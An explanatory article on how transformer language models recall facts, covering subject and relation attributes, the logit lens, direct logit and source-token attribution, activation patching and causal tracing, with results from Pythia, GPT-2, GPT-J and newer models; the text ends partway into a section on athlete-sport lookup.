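# How language models combine an entity's attributes when answering factual questions

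## Facts, queries and the parts of a transformer

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. In factual recall, it completes a prompt such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" with something it learned in training, in this case "Italy". The name of the building suggests Italy, Rome and ancient, while the words "is in the country of" suggest Italy, Spain, Egypt and every other country. Italy is the only word on both lists, and the model has to reach it without a database to look it up in. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside trained networks, studies how the model does this.

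### Subject, relation and attribute

*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) represents a fact as a triple (s, r, a) of subject, relation and attribute. In the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", the subject s is the entity, the Colosseum, and the relation r is what the prompt asks about it, "is in the country of". The model has to supply the attribute a, which is Italy.

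Two larger sets surround each triple. The subject attributes, S, are everything true of the subject under any relation, so for the Colosseum they include Italy, Rome and ancient. The relation attributes, R, are everything that could answer the relation for some subject, which here means all countries. In symbols:

S = { a′ : (s, r′, a′) is a fact for some relation r′ }

R = { a′ : (s′, r, a′) is a fact for some subject s′ }

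The correct answer is in both S and R. For "Michael Jordan plays in the league called the", S contains basketball, the Chicago Bulls and the United States, R contains the NFL, the NHL and the PGA, and both contain the NBA.

The overlap can contain more than one candidate answer, however. Cristiano Ronaldo is from Portugal but played for years in Spain, so both countries belong to S and to R for the prompt "Cristiano Ronaldo is from the country of". Intersecting the two sets would not be enough to select Portugal.

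Chughtai and colleagues wrote 106 prompts by hand, covering ten relations. To limit ambiguity, they avoided openings like "The Eiffel Tower is in", which both Paris and France complete correctly. They kept only prompts for which the model ranked the right answer among its top ten tokens. GPT-4 drafted the lists of subject and relation attributes and the researchers pruned them, so each set is only a sample of the full one. The results cover clear, categorical facts that the model already knows, and may not apply to vague or obscure ones.

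### Inside a transformer

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the transformer the standard architecture for large language models. It operates on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The older models GPT-2 and GPT-J have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and less common names break into several tokens. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, give the example of Pietro Mennea, whose name becomes Piet, ro, Men and nea. The two positions that matter most in what follows are the last subject token ("nea" in that name) and the final token of the prompt ("of" in the Colosseum prompt), from which the model predicts the answer. Answers can also span several tokens, so researchers often measure only the first, such as "Wash" for Washington.

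The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers called its embedding, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes updates and adds them to the vector it received. The vector at each position is therefore a running sum, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. A layer makes two updates, one from attention and one from a feed-forward component called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron):

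x(l) = x(l−1) + attention(l) + MLP(l)

Here x(l) is the vector at one token position after layer l, and x(0) is the embedding. The equation leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation. Under this equation, the last vector equals the embedding plus the updates from every layer. Information that one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it by adding the negative.

Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between token positions. An attention layer runs several heads in parallel and adds their outputs together. Researchers label heads by layer and number, so L22H15 is head 15 in layer 22.

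A head performs two separate computations. One determines where it looks. The head computes a query from the vector at the current position and a key from the vector at each position up to and including that one, and the better a key matches the query, the larger the share of attention that position receives. The shares add up to one. The other computation determines what the head copies: it multiplies the vector at each source position by a matrix that training has fixed, which selects some of the information there and rewrites it for later use. The output of a head at position i is then

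head(i) = Σ A(i, j) · W x(j), summed over positions j ≤ i

where A(i, j) is the share of attention that position i gives to position j, and W is the head's copying matrix. Because this is a sum over source positions, a researcher can split it and ask how much came from "Colosseum" and how much from "country". Elhage and colleagues stress that the two computations are separable. A change in the question can make a head attend more or less to the Colosseum, but what the head copies from a given vector at that position stays the same apart from its size.

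An MLP layer transforms the vector at one position without using any other position. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function that damps weak responses, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) illustrates this with an idealised account of the prompt "Michael Jordan plays". An attention head first copies the information "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". The first MLP matrix responds to the two names together, and the second adds what the model associates with that person, such as playing basketball or belonging to the Chicago Bulls. Another attention head then copies this information to the last position. Beckmann acknowledges that in real networks the same information is usually spread across many neurons, but the weights can still link a name to its associations.

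After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector at the final token into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), summed over all tokens u

where z(v) is the logit of token v. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences count. A token that leads another by 2 is about 7.4 times as probable, since e² ≈ 7.4.

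In a real model, members of both candidate sets rank near the top by logit. The table gives ranks that Chughtai and colleagues measured in Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters that is small and old by 2026 standards.

| Prompt (after "Fact:") | Answer | Other relation attributes | Other subject attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Colosseum is in the country of | Italy (1st) | Albania (2nd), Egypt (14th), Greece (16th) | Rome (3rd), ancient (34th), ruins (98th) |
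| Michael Jordan plays in the league called the | NBA (1st) | NFL (10th), PGA (14th), NHL (35th) | United States (7th), USA (24th), Chicago Bulls (40th) |
| Stephen Hawking is a professor at the university of | Cambridge (1st) | Edinburgh (2nd), Manchester (3rd), Oxford (4th) | CBE (31st), England (32nd), cosmology (47th) |

Rome ranks third even though it is not a country. This is weak evidence on its own, because Rome and Italy are so closely associated that anything favouring one may also raise the other. The British honour CBE is stronger evidence. It ranks 31st in a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, even though it is not a sensible continuation of "university of", apparently because Hawking held that honour.

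### Why word order matters

Transformers of this kind have a causal mask, which sets the attention from any position to all later positions to zero, so each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The vectors at the positions of "The Colosseum" are therefore the same in "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" and "Fact: The Colosseum is in the city of". When the model processes the name, it has no information yet about which attribute the prompt will require, so it is useful to gather many attributes that might be needed later. This build-up is called subject enrichment. The last subject token is the natural place for it because it is the only position within the name that can draw on the whole name.

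Words that come before the subject can affect how the model represents it. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on prompts like "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". They took the vector at the last subject token from a run with one year and inserted it into a run with a different year. The logit of the answer for the inserted year rose, the logit of the competing answer fell, and the logits of answers for other years hardly changed. So a year that precedes the name changes the information the model assembles about the person. The causal mask would prevent this if the year came after the name.

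Putting the relation first, as in "The capital of France is", gives the model the same opportunity. Still, the flow of information to the final token looks broadly similar in either order. Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the final token to the subject, a few layers at a time, and found that subject information arrived in the same range of layers whether the subject came first or later in the prompt. Blocking the relation words did more damage, and over more layers, when they came first. The researchers attributed this to GPT-like models' heavy dependence on whatever token comes first. *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that when the relation came first, it still took effect earlier than the subject, but by a less obvious margin.

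Order can also change how often a model is right. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 models multiple-choice questions about a passage. Average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage at the start and 54.5% with the passage after the question and options. In encoder-only models, which let every token attend in both directions, the gap was close to zero. When the researchers kept the passage first but blocked the options from attending to it, accuracy fell to 42.5%, which suggests that the mask causes the gap.

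Repeating the prompt partly gets around the mask, since every token in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested this on seven commercial models from early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Repetition significantly improved results in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly worsened them in none. The benefit mostly disappeared when the models reasoned step by step, perhaps because such reasoning often begins by restating the question. The experiments used benchmark questions rather than one-line facts, but the same constraint on attention applies to both.

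### Two senses of combining attributes

"Combining attributes" can mean two things. In the Colosseum example, the question is about a single attribute, the country. The model combines the candidates suggested by the name with those suggested by the relation words, and one token scores highest. Most mechanistic work on factual recall has studied this case.

In other prompts the question itself involves several attributes. Chughtai and colleagues mention "The largest church in the world is located in the city of", where a person would first identify the church and then recall its city. *Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) studies "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is", in which the answer to one question becomes the subject of the next. The prompt about Ronaldo in 2010 is another example, because several clubs fit the athlete and the relation, and the correct one depends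 on the year. A model may merge candidates well and still fail at such questions. For example, the Mozart prompt doesn't name his mother, so it has no last subject token for her where the early layers could gather her attributes.

### The three-stage account

Geva and colleagues proposed that early layers add many of the subject's attributes to the representation of its last token, and that information about the relation passes to the prompt's final token. Attention heads in later layers then use this information to extract the matching attribute from the subject's representation.

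This is the usual starting hypothesis, and it comes from experiments on GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). Experiments on newer models support parts of it. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) replaced the vector at the final token with one from another prompt and recorded the layers at which the answer changed to match that prompt. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, the relation began to control the answer at around layer 10 and the subject at around layer 20. The order was the same in three other models.

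The boundaries between the stages are less certain. Yu and colleagues count four stages, with separate enrichment and extraction steps for the subject and the relation. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, found that enrichment for a single fact often runs through several non-adjacent layers, and that for most facts a different set of layers can do the same thing. Researchers also disagree about extraction. Geva and colleagues hold that attention heads pick out the requested attribute, whereas Chughtai and colleagues argue that many heads extract attributes that weren't requested, and that the right answer scores highest only when all the contributions are added together.

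## How a component's contribution to an answer is measured

Geva et al. and Chughtai et al. disagree about what individual attention heads add to an answer, so their dispute depends on how researchers measure those additions. Some tools convert vectors from an ordinary run of the model into token scores. Others change something inside the model and record the effect on the answer. Most studies use both, because a vector can contain information that the model never uses.

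### The logit lens

The unembedding normally converts only the last layer's vector into logits. The logit lens applies the same conversion to a vector from an earlier layer:

lens(l) = LayerNorm(x(l)) · U

Here x(l) is the residual stream after layer l, and U is the unembedding matrix. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the method as setting the updates of all later layers to zero. At the final token of the Colosseum prompt, the lens shows the layer at which Italy first outranks Rome. At the last subject token, it lists words that already score highly when the vector is decoded. Geva and colleagues looked for subject attributes this way.

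The lens works only if earlier layers store information in roughly the same form as the last one, and in some models they don't. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction in more than half of the layers was often the input token. The lens was also biased towards some words. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average predictions diverged from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits. By comparison, the final predictions of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters diverged by 0.0068 bits.

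Their remedy, the tuned lens, adds a learned correction for each layer:

tuned(l) = LayerNorm(A x(l) + b) · U

Training chooses the matrix A and the vector b so that the output matches the model's final predictions as closely as possible. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports a decoding accuracy in middle layers of about 0.05 to 0.08 with the plain lens and 0.30 to 0.36 with a learned one.

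However, a learned correction might rely on a statistical association that the model itself does not use. Belrose and colleagues checked for this by finding the directions that most influenced the tuned lens and removing them from the model's vectors. These directions also tended to have an unusually large influence on the model's output.

Even with an accurate lens, later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and information the model relies on may never rank near the top (*PatchLens*, 2026). *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) therefore treats a high lens score as evidence of what a vector represents, and uses interventions to test whether the model relies on that information.

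### Direct logit attribution

The logit lens converts the residual stream at a given layer into a score for each possible next token. Direct logit attribution applies the same conversion to the output of a single attention head or MLP layer. This works because the residual stream is the sum of the initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier components, and the output layer is linear if the scale of the final normalization is held fixed.

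The vector that reaches the output layer is a sum:

r = e + Σ c

where e is the token's embedding and each c is the output of one head or MLP layer at that position. The unembedding is a matrix multiplication, so applying it to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each term and adding up.

LayerNorm complicates this, because it acts on r before the unembedding does. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, and applies a scale and shift that training has fixed. Only the division is a problem, since σ depends on all the components together. Researchers record σ from the actual run and treat it as a constant. As *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) explains, this leaves the result of the computation unchanged while making the map linear. The logit of a token v then splits into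 separate shares:

logit(v) = Σ (c · u(v)) / σ + constant

The sum runs over the embedding and every component. The vector u(v) is the unembedding vector for v, with the mean subtraction and the fixed scale folded in. Each share is that component's direct logit attribution for v, and the shares add up exactly to the model's logit. Because a component has a share for every token in the vocabulary, a researcher can sort the tokens by share to see which ones the component promotes. The same method can divide an MLP layer's share among its individual neurons.

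Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so a component's share needs a baseline. Chughtai and colleagues subtract the mean logit over the vocabulary. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), a study of how DeepMind's model Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, mentions subtracting the mean over the possible answers instead. That second baseline can hide a whole mechanism. If a head raises every country's logit by 1 and leaves other logits unchanged, its share for Italy is about 1 relative to the average token but zero relative to the average country.

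Chughtai and colleagues make a similar criticism of an earlier analysis of the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". That analysis measured the logit of Mary minus the logit of John. Anything that raised all names equally cancelled out, so the analysis did not explain how the model came to predict a name at all. In factual recall, measuring Italy minus Spain would similarly hide a head that promotes all countries equally. Their study therefore tracks many subject attributes and relation attributes alongside the correct answer.

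Because σ is held fixed, a component's share also differs from how much the logit would fall if the component were removed. Suppose the score for Italy is 20 before division by σ, one head supplies 5 of it, and σ is 10. The logit is 2.0 and the head's share is 0.5. If removing the head lowers σ to 9, the logit becomes 15/9, or about 1.67, so it falls by only 0.33.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this discrepancy for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 text sequences. They computed the true direct effect by subtracting a head's output from the last vector and letting LayerNorm recalculate σ:

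direct effect(c) = LayerNorm(r) · U − LayerNorm(r − c) · U

Direct logit attribution differed from this value by about 49% on average. When the researchers fine-tuned the model to work with a constant in place of σ, the error fell to zero, as expected mathematically.

An average over all heads and general text may not describe the few heads that matter most for a factual prompt. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared logit-lens scores for individual neurons with direct effects measured by intervention, and found that they differed only in magnitude. Attribution therefore seems more reliable for identifying which tokens a component favours than for measuring exactly how much it adds.

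### Splitting a head by source position

As the earlier formula for a head shows, its output is itself a sum over source positions. The copying matrix W in that formula is the product of a value matrix, which selects information, and an output matrix, which writes it into the residual stream. The part of the head's contribution to token v that comes from position k is therefore

contribution(k, v) = attention(k) × value(k) × output matrix × u(v) / σ

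where value(k) is the normalised vector at position k multiplied by the value matrix. Adding these contributions over all positions gives back the head's direct logit attribution. This is source-token attribution, and it introduces no approximation beyond the fixed σ. Chughtai and colleagues add up the contributions from the subject's tokens and, separately, those from the relation words.

Attention alone is a poor measure of a head's contribution, because it shows where the head reads but not what it writes. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) illustrates this with a question whose answer is a person called Yuki, where the relevant passage mentions the Eiffel Tower. One head gives "Eiffel Tower" 0.30 of its attention but writes nothing in the direction of "Yuki", so its contribution is about zero. Another head gives "Eiffel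 Tower" only 0.08 of its attention but contributes 1.3.

The researchers used this measure to find heads that retrieve answers from long passages in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads cut a score for overlap with the correct answers from 0.401 to zero, while disabling 50 heads chosen by an established attention-based method cut it to 0.292. Part of that gap came from other differences between the methods. When the researchers changed only the quantity measured, from contribution to attention, disabling 50 heads cut the score to 0.148. In Gemma-3-27B, disabling heads selected by attention did more damage than disabling those selected by contribution. Measuring contribution therefore made the selection more reliable across models, but not better in every one.

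As an example of source-token attribution, the table gives the direct contributions of head L22H15 in Pythia-2.8b on the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", as measured by Chughtai and colleagues. They did not list the subject's contribution to "games", so that entry is the total minus the contribution from the relation words.

| Token | From "Michael Jordan" | From the relation words | Whole head |
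|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | 0.397 | 1.026 | 1.427 |
| games | about 0.27 | 1.082 | 1.354 |
| sports | 0.344 | 0.990 | 1.340 |

The relation words alone put "games" ahead of "basketball" by 0.056. The name puts "basketball" ahead by more than that, so "basketball" leads once the head adds the two parts. The columns do not sum exactly because the head also reads a little from other positions.

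The head's final preference is weak, since basketball's lead of 0.073 would make it only about 8% more probable than "games" if nothing else in the model distinguished them. The subject's contribution is also fairly unspecific, with football (0.354) and soccer (0.336) close behind basketball. The model's confidence in the answer must come from many such contributions combined.

### Sorting heads into types

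Chughtai and colleagues use source-token attribution to classify heads. For each relation, they compute two averages of a head's contribution to the correct answer over all prompts with that relation, one for the part that comes from the subject's tokens and one for the part that comes from the relation words. They call the head a subject head or a relation head if the corresponding average is more than ten times the other, and a mixed head otherwise.

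L22H15 is clearly mixed. On the Jordan prompt, the relation words contribute about 2.6 times as much to the answer as the name does. On "Tom Brady plays the sport of", the name contributes more to "football" (0.893) than the relation words do (0.561). Averaged over these two prompts and one about the baseball player Mike Trout, the name's contribution is 0.60 and the relation words' is 0.73.

The labels depend on the relation, so the same head can be of one type for sports and another for countries. They also don't indicate the size of a head's contribution, because a head that adds 0.01 can have the same ratio as one that adds 1. The researchers defend the distinction between subject heads and relation heads, but acknowledge that the boundaries of the mixed category are fuzzy and somewhat arbitrary. For example, heads with ratios of 9 and 11 get different labels even though they behave almost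 identically.

### The same decomposition applied to a probe

Source-token attribution explains a score the model gives to a possible next token. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) uses the same decomposition to explain the output of a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal vectors. The probe predicts which relation, such as "child" or "crosses", connects two entities.

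In one example, the model reads a sentence about a Bollywood actor's wife, with the names of her husband and one of her children blanked out, and then rewrites it with the blanks filled in. Just before the model produces the child's name, Tiger Shroff, the researchers record what each attention head adds to the residual stream. The probe can use any number in these outputs as a feature. It multiplies each feature it uses by a learned weight and adds up the results to get one score per relation.

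To explain a prediction, the method first compares the probe's weights for the predicted relation with its weights for the alternatives:

ΔW = weights for the predicted relation − weighted average of the weights for all other relations

The strongest alternatives count most in the average. A head's HeadScore is then

HeadScore(h) = Σ ΔW(m) · x(m), summed over the features m that come from head h

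where x(m) is the value of feature m. Since each head's output is a sum over source tokens, every feature splits in the same way, and the TokenScore of token j is

TokenScore(j) = Σ ΔW(m) · x(m, j), summed over all features m

where x(m, j) is the part of feature m that the head read from position j. A positive score is evidence for the predicted relation and a negative score is evidence against it. Mathematically, ΔW takes the place that the unembedding has in direct logit attribution.

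Replacing the unembedding with a probe changes what the scores explain. The unembedding is part of the model, but the researchers trained the probe's weights themselves, so the probe may rely on information that the model doesn't use to predict the next word. Popovič and Färber state that the scores explain the probe's decision, not the model's internal computation.

The scores can help explain why a probe succeeds or fails. In a sentence about a bridge crossing a river, "crosses" scored highly, but so did "bridge", which often accompanies the relation without expressing it. The researchers therefore tested whether probes in four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, relied mainly on such cue words. A token's score correlated only weakly, at about 0.1, with how characteristic the word was of the predicted relation. The two matched strongly in between 5.3% and 7.7% of the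 probes' errors.

### Changing the computation

Researchers test whether a model depends on some piece of information by intervening on its computation. The intervention can block a route, replace a vector or remove a component.

Attention knockout stops one token position from attending to another. Geva and colleagues set the attention score between the two positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes that attention weight zero and redistributes the attention among the other positions. They did this for every head in a window of neighbouring layers, nine at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, and measured how much the probability of the answer changed.

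A large drop shows that information the model needs travels directly along that route in those layers, but not what that information is. A small drop is harder to interpret, because the information may have travelled in a layer outside the window or through a third position.

The same researchers used a related method, sublayer knockout, to find which components add attributes to the last subject token. They set the outputs of either the attention sublayers or the MLP sublayers at that position to zero for ten layers in a row. They then counted how many of the subject's attributes they could still find there with the logit lens.

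Activation patching takes an internal vector from one run and inserts it into another:

effect = f(prompt B, with vector a taken from prompt A) − f(prompt B)

Here f is a measure of the answer, usually a difference between two logits. Niwa and colleagues' experiment on years and Agarwal's experiment on relations and subjects both worked this way.

The method can also test whether a head carries a particular kind of information. Chughtai and colleagues took the outputs of five relation heads from a prompt about one athlete and inserted them into a prompt about another. If these heads carried information about the first athlete, the model should have done worse at naming the second athlete's sport, but on average it did not.

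Patching measures a component's total effect, including everything that later components do with the inserted vector. But the result depends on the pair of prompts. If both ask about sports, swapping a vector that only represents "this is a question about sports" changes nothing, even if the model needs that vector to answer.

Patching is also slow, because each component needs its own run. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimates can be poor, especially for the residual stream. Removing LayerNorm made no significant difference to the estimates, although Baroni and colleagues had expected it to improve them.

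Ablation removes a component's output or replaces it with something uninformative, such as its average value or its output on unrelated text. The choice of replacement affects the result. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that setting a head's output to zero could increase the correct token's lead even when the head's direct effect was positive. Self-repair also complicates the measurement, because later parts of the model compensate for the missing component. In the same study, the change in LayerNorm's scale alone made up for about 30% of a removed head's direct effect on average.

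To avoid most of this compensation, Chughtai and colleagues ablated only the direct path from a component to the logits. They removed the component's output only from the vector that the output layer converts into logits. Every later head and MLP layer still receives its usual input, so their outputs do not change. The formula given above for the direct effect applies when nothing replaces the missing output. This ablation measures only the component's direct contribution and leaves out its effects through later layers.

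### Where direct attribution misleads

Direct logit attribution also omits a component's effects through later layers, which are important in factual recall. An MLP layer that adds "Italy" to the vector at "Colosseum" has no direct path to the logits at the final token, because only attention can carry information between positions. Direct attribution at the final token therefore assigns no contribution to that layer, even if the answer depends on it, and instead assigns it to the attention head that later copies the information across.

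Components at the final token can also have indirect effects. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* used activation patching on the 45 components of Chinchilla with the largest direct effects. Their total effects only partly matched their direct effects, and the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Gema and colleagues compared the ten heads with the highest contribution scores to the ten that mattered most under activation patching. The two lists shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. Gema and colleagues recommend treating the heads that their method selects as important collectively, which is what their ablations tested, rather than individually.

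An attribution can also be high when a component does nothing useful for the answer. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes such a case in a four-layer transformer. Head L0H2 writes information in the first layer, and six of the eight heads in the third layer together erase about 91% of it by writing its negative. When the researchers prevented these heads from reading L0H2's output, most of the erasure stopped, so the heads were reacting to that output rather than opposing it by chance.

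Direct attribution treats the output of attention head L0H2 as if it reached the output layer intact, which makes the head appear to favour certain words. One is "bottom", the correct completion of "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". When the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text 300 times, its attributed preference for "bottom" over "top" stayed the same, so the preference could not have come from the sentence about the cupboard. The attributions of four other high-attribution heads changed sharply under the same test.

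The sum of all contributions is still correct because the erasing heads receive negative attributions, but L0H2's share is misleading if interpreted without them. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing a component on varied prompts with different correct answers, and also using activation patching. They studied one head in one small model, so it is unclear how common the problem is in larger models. Erasure should matter less for heads close to the output, since fewer components follow them.

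Source-token attribution can also mislead because a head may read information from a position where it did not originate. In the Jordan prompt, the relation words come after the subject, so they can already contain information about Jordan when L22H15 reads them. Chughtai and colleagues tested this by blocking attention to the subject from every relation word except the last. For Tom Brady, football fell from first to tenth place among the tokens that L22H15 promoted from the relation words, but for Michael Jordan, basketball rose from second to first. Some of what the method credits to the relation words can therefore come from the subject.

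Chughtai and colleagues consider the split mostly meaningful for their short prompts, but think it could be misleading for longer ones, where a model has more opportunity to move information and store it on intermediate tokens. Gema and colleagues applied the same split to prompts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, comparing the contribution from the whole relevant passage with that from an equal length of other text. A high score shows that a head reads something useful for the answer at those positions, but not where the model first assembled it.

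## How attributes are gathered at the subject's last token

### Finding the position that matters

Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL predicts "Seattle". The answer depends on the building's name, which appears several tokens earlier, so information about the building has to pass through some of the vectors in between. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method called causal tracing to find which vectors carry it.

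Causal tracing runs the model three times. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt as usual and the researchers record every internal vector. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so the model loses information about the subject and will probably answer wrongly. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one vector from the clean run, at one position and one layer. If the correct answer becomes more likely again, that vector carries information that the noise had destroyed. Two differences in probability measure this:

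total effect = p(clean) − p(corrupted)

indirect effect = p(restored) − p(corrupted)

Here p is the probability of the correct answer in each run. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered p by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector, the one at the last subject token after layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points, or nearly half. This strong effect at the subject's last token was a new discovery. Vectors at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects, as expected, because the model computes its answer from them.

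A restored vector contains the outputs of all earlier layers, so the researchers also restored MLP and attention outputs separately. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

In a further test, they restored a vector but forced the MLP layers at that position to keep their outputs from the corrupted run. Restoring a vector from one of the lowest layers now had almost no effect, while restoring one from a higher layer worked nearly as well as before. The low-layer vector evidently identifies the subject, but MLP layers still have to process it before the answer becomes available. Freezing the attention layers in the same way did not have this effect.

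Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network each recall some properties of the subject, that these properties accumulate at the subject's last token, and that attention later copies the sum to the end of the prompt. Causal tracing supports the claim about where this happens better than the rest of the account. It measures the recovery of one answer, so it cannot show whether the vector at the last subject token contains only "Seattle" or also many other attributes.

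### Merging the pieces of a name

Before an MLP layer can add facts about the Space Needle, the vector at the last token must contain information about the whole name. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied how models merge tokens, using ordinary English words instead of names. They took words that Llama 2 7B normally reads as one token, such as "poor", and split each into two, such as "po" and "or". If the model merges the tokens successfully, the vector at "or" should end up close to the vector for the undivided "poor".

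They measured closeness near the end of the network by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The split "po or" scored 0.91 against "poor", but "err or" scored only 0.48 against "error". A bad merge changes what the model predicts. After "advance" and "d", for instance, it predicted "raft", as though the "d" had begun the new word "draft".

The researchers then compared thousands of pairs in which one split succeeded and the other failed. "Po or" and "err or" end in the same token, so any difference at that token must come from the previous one through attention. Copying the attention output of the second layer (layer 1, counting from zero) from the successful run into the failed run closed 53% of the gap in similarity to the successful word. In pairs with the same first token, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output closed only 1% of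 the gap, while copying the MLP output closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in information about the earlier token, and the MLP layer combines it with the current token.

The same division of labour appeared in twelve models from eight families, within the first 6% to 30% of their layers. In words of up to six tokens, the merge still happened at the last token, and the tokens in between relayed information. Names may behave differently. Busigin and Pinter could only study words that also exist as single tokens, and a name like Pietro Mennea has no single-token version for comparison.

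### Counting the attributes

To find out what the merged representation contains, Geva and colleagues used 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly and 1,199 that GPT-J did. For each subject, they searched Wikipedia for related paragraphs and kept those that mentioned the subject by name. They split these into tokens and removed common words and short fragments, which left more than 1,000 candidate attributes per subject. They then applied the logit lens to a vector and took its 50 highest-scoring tokens. The attributes rate is the share of these tokens that are on the candidate list:

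attributes rate = (top-50 tokens that are candidates) / 50

The rate at the subject's last token rose through the layers to nearly 50%. In the middle and upper layers, it was much higher than at the subject's first token, the token after the subject or the final token of the prompt.

The ice hockey player Mark Messier illustrates the build-up in GPT-2 XL. At layer 25, the top tokens for his name included "Jr", "Sr" and "Architects". By layer 35 they included "hockey", "NHL" and "Rangers".

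The researchers computed the same rate for the embeddings of the subject's tokens to check whether some of these attributes are present before any layer has run. The best single token in each name averaged 19.3% in GPT-2 XL and 28.6% in GPT-J, while the mean of all the embeddings in a name reached only 4.1% and 11.5%. A distinctive token's embedding can provide many attributes, but most must come from the layers.

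The attributes rate is a rough measure, because a word can appear in a paragraph that mentions someone without being true of that person. The top tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Part of the increase could also come from the logit lens being less accurate in early layers. Geva and colleagues think this cannot explain the whole trend, since the rate was still rising in the last few layers, where the lens is more accurate.

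Another experiment confirmed that the model uses the vector at this position. The researchers blocked attention from the final token to all but one of the subject tokens. The probability of the answer typically fell by 50% to 100% when the last subject token was blocked, but the prediction usually stayed the same when that token was the one left unblocked.

### Which layers add them

Geva and colleagues used sublayer knockout to test which components the build-up depends on. Removing early MLP layers in GPT-2 XL reduced the attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88% on average, while removing attention layers reduced it by less than 30%. GPT-J showed a similar pattern.

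The researchers also looked at what individual neurons in these MLP layers write. An MLP layer's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, and the logit lens can decode each vector. For the composer Leonard Bernstein, one of the dominant vectors in layer 4 favoured "violin", "opera" and "composer". For Mark Walters, an English footballer, one in layer 10 favoured "midfielder" and "striker", but also "touchdowns" and "rebounds", which belong to other sports. Some neurons seem to add a broad topic rather than a specific fact. The researchers picked these examples by hand and did not measure how common such neurons are.

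Early MLP layers may be less dominant in other model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated causal tracing and sublayer knockout on several models. Llama 3.2 1B followed the GPT pattern. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on it, early attention layers mattered more than MLP layers.

The Qwen result is less certain than the GPT one because two of the tests disagreed. Restoring the outputs of early attention layers had a large effect, but holding those layers in their corrupted state hardly reduced the recovery. Choe and colleagues argue that the second intervention did not suppress attention enough, and knocking out five layers at a time again supported a role for attention. Even if they are right, the attention layers may not store the facts. An MLP layer cannot look up Michael Jordan from "Jordan" alone,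 so removing the attention that combines the first and last names could also prevent the lookup.

### A lookup table for athletes

Knockout shows that the MLP layers are needed but not how they turn a name into facts. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Finding*, tried to explain this neuron by neuron. They studied a narrow task in which Pythia-2.8B names the sport of each of 1,500 athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football. They included only athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%.

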